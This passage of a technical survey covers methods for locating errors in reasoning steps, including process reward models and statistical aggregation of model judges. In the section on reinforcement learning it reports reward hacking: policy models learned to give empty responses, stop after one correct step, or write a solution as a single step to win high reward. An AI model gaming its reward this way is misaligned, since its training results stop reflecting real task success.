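Late flags are common enough to need their own parameter. Yeadon and colleagues had eight model judges read 107 flawed physics solutions without the reference answer. The judges named the right step in 26% of verdicts, a later step in 21%, an earlier one in 15% and no step in 38%. The late-flag rate also depends on what the judges are shown. When the prompt included the correct answer, they missed fewer errors (17%) but flagged too late more often (35%), perhaps because they worked backwards from the conclusion.

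Whether a step after the first error counts as wrong also depends on the judge's instructions. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) instructs its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* instructs its judge to mark every step after an error as wrong.

The more steps a correct solution has, the more likely a judge is to flag it. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag 19% of correct four-step solutions and 64% of correct 20-step ones. When Yeadon and colleagues showed judges one step at a time and hid the others, the weakest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged at least one step in about 82% of error-free solutions. On average, the judges located the error in 20% of flawed solutions, compared with 26% when they saw the whole solution.

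### A separate truth value for every step

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) gives each step its own hidden truth value. A true step may then follow a false one, so four steps have 16 possible labellings instead of five. This matches the convention in which a judge assesses each claim independently.

Let x be the problem, z the written solution, v the list of truth values and y the final answer. The model is

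P(v, y | x, z) = P(v | x, z) × P(y | x, z, v)

A language model assigns probability P(v | x, z) to the labels v given the problem x and solution z, and P(y | x, z, v) to the answer y given the labels as well. When the correct answer y* is known, the posterior probability of each labelling v is proportional to P(v | x, z) P(y* | x, z, v).

Suppose a solution reaches a wrong answer. The language model gives "all steps correct" a probability of 0.6 and "only step 2 wrong" a probability of 0.1. The correct answer has a probability of 0.02 after the all-correct labels and 0.4 after the labels that flag step 2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.012 and 0.040, so given the correct answer, the labelling that flags step 2 is more than three times as likely as the all-correct one.

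Twenty steps have over a million possible labellings, too many to score them all, so Kim and colleagues search:

1. Go through the steps in order and give each the label with the higher score.
2. Pick a step at random and flip its label.
3. Keep the flip if the product rises. If it falls, keep the flip with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
4. Repeat, usually 200 times. Raising the ratio to a growing power makes the search less and less likely to accept a fall.

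They tested the search with four small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on solutions in which they had introduced errors into about half the steps. They compared the search with several ways of prompting the same model for labels, including some that put the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives the share of steps labelled correctly, as a range over the four models.

| Problems | Best prompting method | Search |
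|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic puzzles about invented creatures) | 0.54–0.69 | 0.91–0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.51–0.70 | 0.84–0.94 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.57–0.70 | 0.61–0.75 |

Random labels would score about 0.5, so the results in mathematics are modest. They also come from unusual errors, because Kim and colleagues changed numbers in individual steps without carrying the change forward. In one of their examples, the solution starts with 17 eggs instead of 16 and still has the correct 9 eggs left to sell three steps later. Real errors usually propagate, so this test provides little evidence about them. Mukherjee and colleagues did carry planted errors forward, but judges still identified them more easily than natural ones.

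Kim and colleagues also tested natural errors outside mathematics, in reasoning by the model Qwen3-4B, treating GPT-4.1's labels as correct. The search labelled 92% of steps correctly on the logic puzzles and 86% on everyday knowledge, compared with 74% and 59% for prompting. It labelled every step correctly in 50% of the puzzle solutions and 59% of the everyday-knowledge solutions, while prompting did so in none. For seven-step solutions to both kinds of problem, they also scored all 128 possible labellings. The correlation between a labelling's probability and its accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.79, depending on the model, so more probable labellings tended to be more accurate.

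The search needs the correct answer, which is unavailable when a model is solving a new problem. Kim and colleagues therefore used labels from the search to fine-tune models that could label steps without it. On the longest logic puzzles, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B labelled 96% of steps correctly, compared with 67% for prompting. When they reversed the flagged statements in Qwen3-4B's own reasoning, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 71.2% to 73.0%. With labels from the prompted model, the same procedure lowered it to 69.7%.

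This method uses the correct answer to tie the hidden labels to the truth, which works only if the error changes the answer. In the x² example, the flawed solution still reaches the correct answer, so the factor P(y* | x, z, v) gives no reason to flag step 2. The label for that step then depends only on the language model's own assessment.

### Learning error positions without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, by researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), removes the correct answer as well. The method returns to the T + 1 positions and uses a language model's token probabilities to score them. The researchers insert a "+" after each step before the candidate position and a "−" after the step at that position. If p_t is the probability that the language model gives to "+" after step t, and 1 − p_t the probability of "−", the score of position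 j is

S(j) = log(1 − p_j) + Σ_{t<j} log p_t

For "no error", the score is the sum of log p_t over all steps. Suppose the probabilities of "+" in the x² example are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60. Without the logarithms, the scores are then

- step 1: 0.05
- step 2: 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67
- step 3: 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.11
- no error: 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.17

These have the same form as the prior probabilities in the four-step table, except that each step now has its own chance of being the first error.

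The EPFL researchers put about 13 solutions into one input, each with a candidate labelling, and average their scores, because scoring one solution at a time only extracts the language model's existing judgement. Earlier labelled solutions act as worked examples for later ones. A set of labellings scores well when each is plausible both on its own and given the ones before it. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had found that language models judge more reliably when they assess several items together.

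The method then trains a PRM to propose error positions that score well. The PRM is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the language model that scores the positions. A bonus for spreading probability over several positions stops the PRM from settling on one too early. It trains on the solutions in PRM800K without their human labels. After training, the PRM scores each solution separately, like any other PRM.

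On *ProcessBench*, the researchers compared this PRM with the same language model scoring solutions one at a time. They measured F1, which here is the harmonic mean of how often the judge finds the exact first error in flawed solutions and how often it accepts correct ones.

| Problems | Language model alone | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.8 | 52.6 |
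| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gains are large, but the PRM is still weak at judging solutions to hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it finds the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and accepts only 48% of correct ones. The researchers acknowledge that it may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

The unsupervised PRM matches supervised PRMs at ranking solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions per problem, and each PRM picked one. The unsupervised PRM's choices were correct 60.1% of the time on average over three benchmarks. Nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including a counterpart that the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels. But this test barely separates good PRMs from bad ones. All ten scored within 0.8 points of each other, while a perfect choice would have scored 69.1%. The benefit was clearer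 for a weak policy model. With up to 256 candidates per problem, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 14.6% to 31.7%, and the best search method beat a majority vote by 6.9 points. For larger models, a majority vote was already hard to beat.

The researchers also used the PRM as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 47.3%, compared with 43.2% when the reward was a check of the final answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 54.3% and 52.6%. Neither model showed signs of exploiting the PRM. When the reward came from the PRM's supervised counterpart, both models began giving empty or very short responses, the 7B model in fewer than 50 iterations.

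A third policy model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, did learn to exploit the unsupervised PRM after about 100 iterations. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped, which earned scores of up to 0.99. The training reward was roughly the lowest step score in a solution, so a solution with fewer steps had fewer chances of a low reward.

To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, the researchers used ordinary supervised training to train another PRM on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. The pattern of labels therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

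### What ties the labels to correctness

The EPFL score doesn't use the true labels. The prompt does fix which symbol means "wrong", because it asks whether each step is mathematically correct, so the two hidden states can't swap names as they can in the Dawid-Skene model. Beyond that, the score depends on the language model's prior knowledge and on how well the labels of different solutions fit together.

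Labels can be easy to predict from one another without being correct. The researchers found that the joint score could become very high when every solution was labelled as wrong at the first step, or every solution as having no error, because after a few such examples the next identical label is easy to predict. They added a penalty that applies when these two labels make up more than about 75% of a batch. The penalty doesn't cover other rules that could also make labels predictable, such as "flag the first step that skips some working".

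Raising the score doesn't necessarily help either. With a small bonus for spreading probability, the PRM reached the highest joint scores, but it gave its answers almost full probability early in training. The researchers warn that such a PRM may have learned spurious patterns in the score. The method also can't easily correct an error that the language model consistently misses, because labelling that step "+" then gives a higher score.

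Evidence that the labels track correctness therefore has to come from outside the method. The strongest evidence is the comparison with human labels on *ProcessBench*, which shows that the labels are clearly informative but often wrong. The ranking and reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence because both measure final answers.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

In the four-step example, every step after a missed error had the same chance of a late flag, but real errors tend to surface at particular steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 commits to an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells and look plausible. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious mistake, since beta cells produce insulin and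 furosemide is a drug. When a method checked each step only against what came before, it reported step 5.

Models misplace some kinds of error more than others. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek*, asked six models to find the first error in school-level solutions. The models placed errors that came from misunderstanding the question much later than they occurred, but did not do this with calculation mistakes. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) reports that in visual puzzles, models tend to overlook the step that missed a visual detail and blame a later, more obvious contradiction. When only the final answer was wrong, they often blamed earlier steps that were sound.

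This can make agreement between judges misleading. In the four-step example, suppose that an error in step 1 is always a misreading of the question that becomes apparent in step 3. A judge flags it with probability 0.1 at step 1, 0.05 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 3, and all the other rates stay the same. If two independent judges now report step 3, the probability that the error began in step 1 is 0.64, and the probability that it began in step 3 is only 0.32. With the original rates, these probabilities were 0.03 and 0.88.

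Wang and colleagues try to recover the origin by checking each step in both directions. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the accepted steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step supports the next one. A step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one is a "mismatch". They prove that counting mismatches as alarms never delays the first alarm and sometimes brings it forward, and that incoming checks alone can't always reproduce the result. Both proofs follow quickly from the definitions and concern the first alarm, which may still not be at the origin. An outgoing check can also fail on a correct step, for instance if the next step relies on something earlier instead.

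Their full method therefore examines mismatches in finer detail and shortlists up to five possible origins. A language model then rewrites each candidate step, checks whether the inconsistency disappears, and picks the most likely origin.

On grade-school problems, the two-way method was hardly better than forward-only checking. With Qwen2.5-32B, both found the first error in 68.1% of flawed solutions. On medical reasoning with planted errors, the two-way method raised the same model's rate from 27.6% to 40.0%, but the share of correct solutions the model accepted fell from 81.8% to 71.1%. An arithmetic task with adjustable depth gives better evidence that delayed exposure is the cause. Forward-only checking was slightly ahead at depth 2 (99.4% to 98.4%), but the two-way method was ahead at depth 8 (56.5% to 46.6%).

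"Origin" can mean either the first false step or the step that caused the wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues give their annotators the example of a body that falls from height R. Step 2 of the solution wrongly uses 2R, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the final number. They label step 2, because deciding which mistake caused the answer would require a second, less reliable judgement.

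*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) and *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) both prompt a model to find the step that "derailed the reasoning", but also to stop at the first step it cannot justify. In the falling-body example, these are different steps. Both papers also tell the model that the final answer is wrong, which rules out "no error". In the original four-step example with one judge, this information alone would raise the probability that the first error is in step 3 from 0.46 to 0.67, and the probability that it is earlier from 0.20 to 0.28.

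## Theory: what shared mistakes do to the estimate

The calculations so far assume that judges make mistakes independently. But two models with similar training data can easily misread the same step in the same way. A rater model that doesn't account for this treats their matching verdicts as independent evidence, and it also wrongly estimates how reliable each judge is.

### Counting one opinion twice

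Take the three judges from the Dawid-Skene example again: 20% of steps are wrong, A catches 90% of them, B and C catch 40% each, and all three flag 5% of correct steps. Suppose B and C flag a step and A accepts it. If the judges are independent,

W = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0032

R = 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0019

and the probability that the step is wrong is 0.63. Now suppose that C simply copies B. C's flag then carries no information, so its factor drops out:

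W = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008

R = 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.038

The probability falls to 0.17, so the majority is probably mistaken.

Even if C copies B on only 10% of steps and judges the rest independently, the probability falls to 0.40. This much copying nearly triples the share of correct steps that both judges flag, from 0.25% under independence to 0.73%, but raises the share of wrong steps that both flag only from 16% to 18%.

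These figures use the judges' true error rates. When a model has to estimate the rates from the verdicts, copying distorts them too. The estimates depend on how often the judges agree, and shared mistakes add a term to the covariance formula:

cov(B, C) = p(1 − p) J_B J_C + e

Here e is the average covariance between B's and C's verdicts once the truth is fixed. The Dawid-Skene model has no such term, so it attributes all the agreement between B and C to accuracy and overestimates J_B and J_C. The formula for J_A has cov(B, C) in the denominator, so the estimate of J_A is too low. The table shows the model's estimates with unlimited data. In every row, the true value of J is 0.85 for A and 0.35 for both B and C. The last two columns give the probability that a step is wrong when only B and C flag it.

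| Steps on which C copies B | Estimated J of A | Estimated J of B and C | Model's probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| All | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the model estimates an error rate of zero for both B and C. It gives every step the same label as B and misclassifies 16% of steps, while A alone misclassifies 6%. With only three judges, the model's fit to the data does not reveal the problem.

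Adding good judges doesn't always help. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for building training sets from many rough labelling rules, gives an example with ten sources. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. The best-fitting model that assumes all ten are independent rates the copies as 100% accurate and the good sources as 50% accurate. Such a model can attribute only one group's agreement to accuracy, and the copies fit better because they always agree, while the good sources occasionally differ.

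A simulation study of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Adding links between judges

One remedy is to put the dependence into the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from the physics of magnets. With v_j = 1 if judge j flags the step, the probability of a set of verdicts, given the truth, is proportional to

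exp( Σ_j h_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} g_jk v_j v_k )

The number h_j describes how readily judge j flags a step. The *coupling* g_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to flag the same steps even when the truth is fixed, and negative if they tend to avoid doing so. The models form a hierarchy:

- With all couplings at zero, the judges are independent and the model is Dawid and Skene's. Ten judges require 21 parameters.
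- With the same couplings for wrong and correct steps, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the model allows for the couplings when it estimates the weights. Ten judges require 66 parameters.
- With separate couplings for wrong and correct steps, the log-odds also contain a term for each pair of judges, so the combination of judges who flag a step is evidence in itself. Ten judges require 111 parameters.

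The half-copying case in the table belongs to the third level. The coupling between B and C is 2.23 on wrong steps and 3.76 on correct ones. The first flag from either judge adds 2.28 to the log-odds that the step is wrong, and the second adds only 0.75. A model that used the true error rates but treated the judges as independent would add 2.54 for each flag.

A related approach is a *latent-factor model*, in which the judges are independent once we know both the truth and a second hidden variable, such as the difficulty of the step. Each judge has a *loading*, λ_j, which measures how strongly the second variable affects that judge. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when the loadings are small, the latent-factor model is approximately the second level of the hierarchy, with g_jk = λ_j λ_k. For ten judges, it has 10 loadings in place of 45 couplings.

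### When independence fails however many judges there are

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges doesn't always fix a rule that assumes judges err independently, even if the rule uses each judge's true error rates. In one of their theorems, every judge is better than chance, but many judges sometimes err on the same step. Suppose that 20% of steps are wrong, and that for one in ten of these, most of the panel misses the error. The rule that assumes independence then misclassifies 2% of all steps even with infinitely many judges, while the error of the best possible rule falls to zero.

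The best rule succeeds because, in the theorem's special setting, the panel is closer to unanimous when it accepts a wrong step than when it accepts a correct one. The rule can therefore treat near-unanimous acceptance as a warning. If a well-disguised error looked just like a correct step to every judge, the verdicts would be the same in both cases and no rule could separate them. In a second theorem, which covers latent factors, the independent rule can again remain worse than the best one, but even the best rule keeps making some errors.

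In their experiments, ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were factually correct. The models were fitted without true labels, and the table gives their accuracy.

| Task | Majority vote | Independent weighted vote | Shared couplings | Separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
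| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points over the independent weighted vote. The choice between shared and separate couplings mattered much less. Separate couplings should have helped most on summaries, where the estimated couplings were nearly four times as strong for good ones as for bad ones. But the model had 111 parameters to estimate from only 1,000 summaries. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned the models' settings by hand for best performance, so the gains may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use.

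### Separating quality from shared biases

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of the dependence. It assumes that judges' scores reflect both an item's true quality and hidden *confounders*, such as the item's length or style, which affect several judges at once.

The method starts from the *precision matrix* Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are fixed. Hidden factors fill in the zeros, and the matrix becomes

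Θ = S − L

S contains the direct links between judges, for instance between two versions of one model. It is *sparse*, meaning that most entries are zero. L contains the effects of the hidden factors and is *low-rank*, meaning that a few factors determine all its entries. A single factor that affects ten judges fills all 100 cells of L, but each cell is a product of two loadings, so ten numbers are enough to describe it. CARE looks for the S and L that minimise

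½ ‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ ( ‖S‖₁ + τ ‖L‖_* )

The first term penalises a poor fit, ‖S‖₁ penalises direct links, and ‖L‖_* penalises additional factors. The settings γ and τ control the strength of these penalties.

The simpler version, CARE-SVD, then splits L into separate factors, takes the strongest as quality, and weights the judges by their loadings on it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated loadings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n items and grows when two factors have similar strengths. The proof requires independent factors with orthogonal loadings. This is demanding because if every judge favours both correct steps and long ones, the loadings on both factors are all positive, so the two sets can't be orthogonal. The method tolerates small departures from this condition.

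The second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no quality and avoids the orthogonality condition. With one yes-or-no confounder, an item is in one of four hidden states: good or bad, with or without the confounder. CARE-Tensor works as follows:

1. Use S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them.
2. Multiply the scores of every trio of judges, one from each group, and average the products over all items. The result is a three-dimensional table, or *tensor*.
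3. Decompose the tensor into four parts, which give the frequency of each state and every judge's average score in it.
4. Decide which two states mean "good", and compute the probability that each item is in one of them.

This extends the three-judge calculation of Jaffe and colleagues, using groups instead of single judges and four states instead of two. Under certain conditions the decomposition is unique. The number of items required for the guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of judges. It also grows with the inverse square of the rarest state's frequency, so if that state becomes ten times rarer, a hundred times as many items are required. The guarantee also assumes that the three groups are independent given the hidden state. In a simulation with 12 judges, dividing them into groups at random instead of by their links increased the error more than tenfold.

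### How well CARE works

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 judges, all small models of up to 14 billion parameters. None of the datasets contains step labels.

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six tasks with numerical scores, such as rating answers or research papers. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on a set of chatbot answers. On that set, averaging the scores worked much better than voting, and CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than that of averaging. Compared with the best alternative on each task, the reduction ranged from 3% for summaries to 25% for restaurant reviews.

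The results on yes-or-no judgements and preferences are more mixed. The table shows accuracy, and "best alternative" is the best of seven methods, including majority voting, Dawid-Skene and GLAD.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best alternative | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
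| Better response (PKU) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Safer response (PKU) | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred response (SHP) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Preferred summary | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of the six tasks. CARE-Tensor beat the vote on all six and was slightly worse than the best alternative on only one. Dawid-Skene was about 15 points below the majority vote on both PKU tasks. Shared mistakes could produce such a result, as in the copying example, but Zhao and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

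Judges also saw the correct answer alongside each of six worthless responses, including a lone semicolon and the words "Thought process:". The majority vote accepted each response between 44% and 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted the semicolon or "Thought process:", but it accepted each of the other four between 37% and 50% of the time.

All these comparisons favour CARE somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues chose its settings using true labels for 15% of the data. Several of the datasets had 5,000 items, so this took 750 labels for each. Labelling 750 steps as hard as those in *Hard2Verify* would take an expert at least 200 hours.

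### Which factor is the truth?

A method can separate the hidden factors correctly and still choose the wrong one as quality. The verdicts alone can't settle the choice. In the copying example, two explanations fit the data equally well:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 20% | 12% |
| A's detection and false-alarm rates | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.62 and 0.17 |
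| B's and C's rates | 0.40 and 0.05 | 1 and 0 |
| Relationship between B and C | C copies B | Independent |

Both predict that all three judges will flag 7.4% of steps, only B and C will flag 4.6%, only A will flag 14.6%, and no judge will flag the other 73.4%, so more data from the same judges would never distinguish them.

More judges help only up to a point. By Walter and Irwig's counting argument, a model with shared couplings needs at least four judges and one with separate couplings needs at least five, and even then the answer may not be unique. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) reports this problem with veterinary tests, where adding a term for dependence left more unknowns than the data could determine. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), a study of tests for a parasitic disease,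 reports earlier findings that different models of dependence give substantially different accuracy estimates but are very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

CARE resolves the ambiguity by assuming that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this assumption. On the four scoring tasks where CARE-SVD found several factors, the strongest factor predicted the human scores best. In another test, they added two human raters and two simple programs that reacted to length or keywords to the judges. The length program dominated the second factor and barely affected the first. The human raters loaded on the first factor, but less than five of the language models did, so this factor may partly reflect a consensus found only among the models.

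The assumption is riskier for step labels, because most steps are correct. By the covariance formula, a property held by a share p of steps contributes to agreement in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 if 5% of steps are wrong, and 0.25 if half of all steps skip some working. If judges respond equally strongly to both properties, skipped working would contribute about five times as much to their agreement as correctness, and CARE would treat skipped working as quality.

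Zhao and colleagues simulated this kind of failure. Of every 12 judges, eight responded only to the confounder, three only to quality and one to both. As the confounder grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell to chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct groups of judges and used a few true labels to identify the good states. Without labels, it identifies those states using the strongest factor in L, so it would be vulnerable to the same mistake.

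### What an anchor set adds, and what it costs

The remedy is an anchor set, whose trusted labels can be included directly in the likelihood. An unlabelled step still contributes W_i + R_i, but a step that an expert has labelled as wrong contributes only W_i, and one labelled as correct contributes only R_i. The labels tie the hidden variable to correctness, while the unlabelled steps still help to estimate the judges' rates. Koukounari and colleagues conclude from their simulations that such labels are necessary when the disease is rare, which corresponds to a dataset with few wrong steps.

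The amount of expert labelling needed depends on the question. Choosing between the two explanations above takes only a few labels if the expert labels steps that only A flagged, because 74% of these are wrong under explanation 1 and none are under explanation 2. If explanation 1 is true, the chance that five such steps are all correct is about 0.1%, so five labels would almost certainly be enough to tell which explanation is right. That would take 80 minutes at the *Hard2Verify* rate.

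Detecting partial copying takes longer. If C copies B on 10% of steps, 40% of the steps that only B and C flag are wrong, instead of 63%. With 50 labels, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to see the difference in most samples. Collecting these labels would take about 13 hours.

Errors that every judge misses are harder to find, because the judges don't disagree about those steps. In the example, if the judges are independent, about 1% of the steps that no judge flags are wrong. If shared blind spots raised this to 5%, a random sample of 100 such steps would contain about five errors instead of one, and labelling the sample would take 27 hours.

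Estimating error rates precisely takes the most expert time. Estimating B's detection rate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05 requires 96 wrong steps. To find them, an expert would have to label 480 steps (128 hours) if 20% of steps are wrong, or 1,920 steps (512 hours) if 5% are wrong.

Statistical corrections can only partly reduce these problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed to estimate the model's performance by more than half. This limit matters most when the judge and the policy model are equally strong, since they may also make the same mistakes.

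### What agreement counts can rule out

Some conclusions need neither an anchor set nor an assumption about dependence. If two judges disagree about a step, at least one is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this observation into a test. The user sets a minimum standard for the judges, such as being right on at least half of the wrong steps and half of the correct ones. A program then checks, for every possible number of wrong steps, whether all the judges could meet the standard. It raises an alarm if there is no number for which they could.

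Suppose one judge flags 70 of 100 steps and another flags 10. If more than 20 steps are wrong, the second judge has caught fewer than half of them. If 20 or fewer are wrong, the first judge has flagged at least 50 correct steps, which is more than half of the correct ones. So at least one judge fails the standard, however their errors are related.

This calculation uses only the number of steps each judge flags. Comparing the verdicts step by step can reveal more. If two judges each flag 50 of the same 100 steps but never flag the same step, exactly one of them is right on each step, so at least one judge catches no more than half of the wrong steps.

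An alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the problem may instead be a test with no valid answer key. The method is also easy to misapply. Corrada-Emmanuel reports an alarm for two graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing "first", "second" or "tie". That alarm should not have sounded, because an answer key with 7 firsts, 13 seconds and 5 ties is consistent with all the counts and leaves both graders above 50% in every category.

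If the alarm doesn't go off, that is only weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because judges who share a mistake don't disagree about it. In the copying example, B and C miss 60% of the wrong steps. The alarm would still not go off, because explanation 2 fits the same verdicts, and under explanation 2 every judge is right on more than half of the wrong steps and more than half of the correct ones.

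## How accurate human and model judges are on individual steps

The reliability of an anchor set depends on the experts who label it, and experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise who had passed a qualifying exam. The experts only had to find the first error in a finished solution, but when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, they hesitated, worked more slowly and produced worse labels. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solution but told them to check every step anyway.

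Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers dropped the solution, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions.

| Problems | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
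| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less often on harder problems and much less often on flawed solutions, partly because agreeing on a flawed solution also requires choosing the same step. Over all four sets, the first three experts agreed on 66% of the retained solutions, or about 46% of all the solutions they labelled.

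### Dropping the disputed solutions

The experts' disagreements are concentrated on particular solutions. If every flawed Omni-MATH solution were equally hard, so that each expert independently gave the consensus label with the same probability, and the other labels never matched, that probability would have to be 0.76 to produce the 47.8% in the table. A fifth expert would then be needed for 17% of the retained solutions, and about 10% of solutions would end without three matching labels. In fact, 27% of the retained solutions needed a fifth expert, and the researchers dropped 30% of solutions even with the easier sets included. Some solutions must therefore be much harder to judge than others, and these are the most likely to be missing from the benchmark.

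Removing the solutions that experts can't settle inflates the measured accuracy of every judge later tested on the rest. If a model judge is right on 80% of the solutions that experts can settle and on 50% of the other 30%, its true accuracy is 71%, but the benchmark will report 80%. Judges will probably also look more independent than they are, since several models may well misjudge the same solution if it divides five experts. Both errors matter when a judge is used to train a policy model, because nobody removes such solutions first.

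The retained labels can also be wrong, because all the experts saw the same reference solution and could make the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues also dropped the few solutions, under 1% of cases, that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts had found no error. But experts who know the right answer will rarely overlook a wrong one, so this low rate is weak evidence of how often they miss errors in solutions with a correct final answer.

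### Mistakes or different standards?

Experts may disagree because some overlook things, or because they have different ideas of what makes a step wrong. The procedure behind *LSR-Ben* gives some evidence on this. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first error in solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could either change their own label or argue back, over two rounds. The researchers kept the 3,595 solutions that had a majority label and dropped the rest, about 15% of the total. They report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the retained solutions, although their figures for the nine subject areas average 81%. On either figure, roughly a third of all solutions lacked a unanimous label after two rounds of discussion.

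An annotator who overlooked a sign error will usually concede when someone points it out. Disagreements that remain after two rounds of argument are more likely to come from different standards, or from problems too hard for the annotators to settle.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) report higher agreement in *AgentProcessBench*. Each step is an action by an AI agent that uses tools such as web search. Two annotators labelled the steps correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of 8,509 steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. This implies that random labels with the same frequencies would have matched on about 53% of steps.

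The study's design makes high agreement easier to reach. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong, so annotators who agree on the first error will also agree on many later steps. The annotators also saw labels from three language models while they worked. When a separate group relabelled 100 of the 1,000 task records without seeing the models' labels, their labels matched the final ones on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels made the work easier without biasing it much, noting that the final labels match those of the three models on only 67% to 72% of steps. But two annotators settled the final labels by discussion, so a new annotator should agree with those labels at least as often as the original two agreed with each other. Agreement was instead five points lower, which suggests that the models' labels had some influence.

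Other high figures also depend on the procedure:

- In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models reason about familiar puzzles, three people agreed pairwise on 89% to 93% of their judgements about errors in steps. Their guidelines told them to mark an error when in doubt. This rule makes people resolve doubtful cases in the same way, whether or not the resulting label is right.
- In *AudioProcessBench*, two people agreed on over 95% of error positions, but only in solutions for which two language models had already given identical labels.
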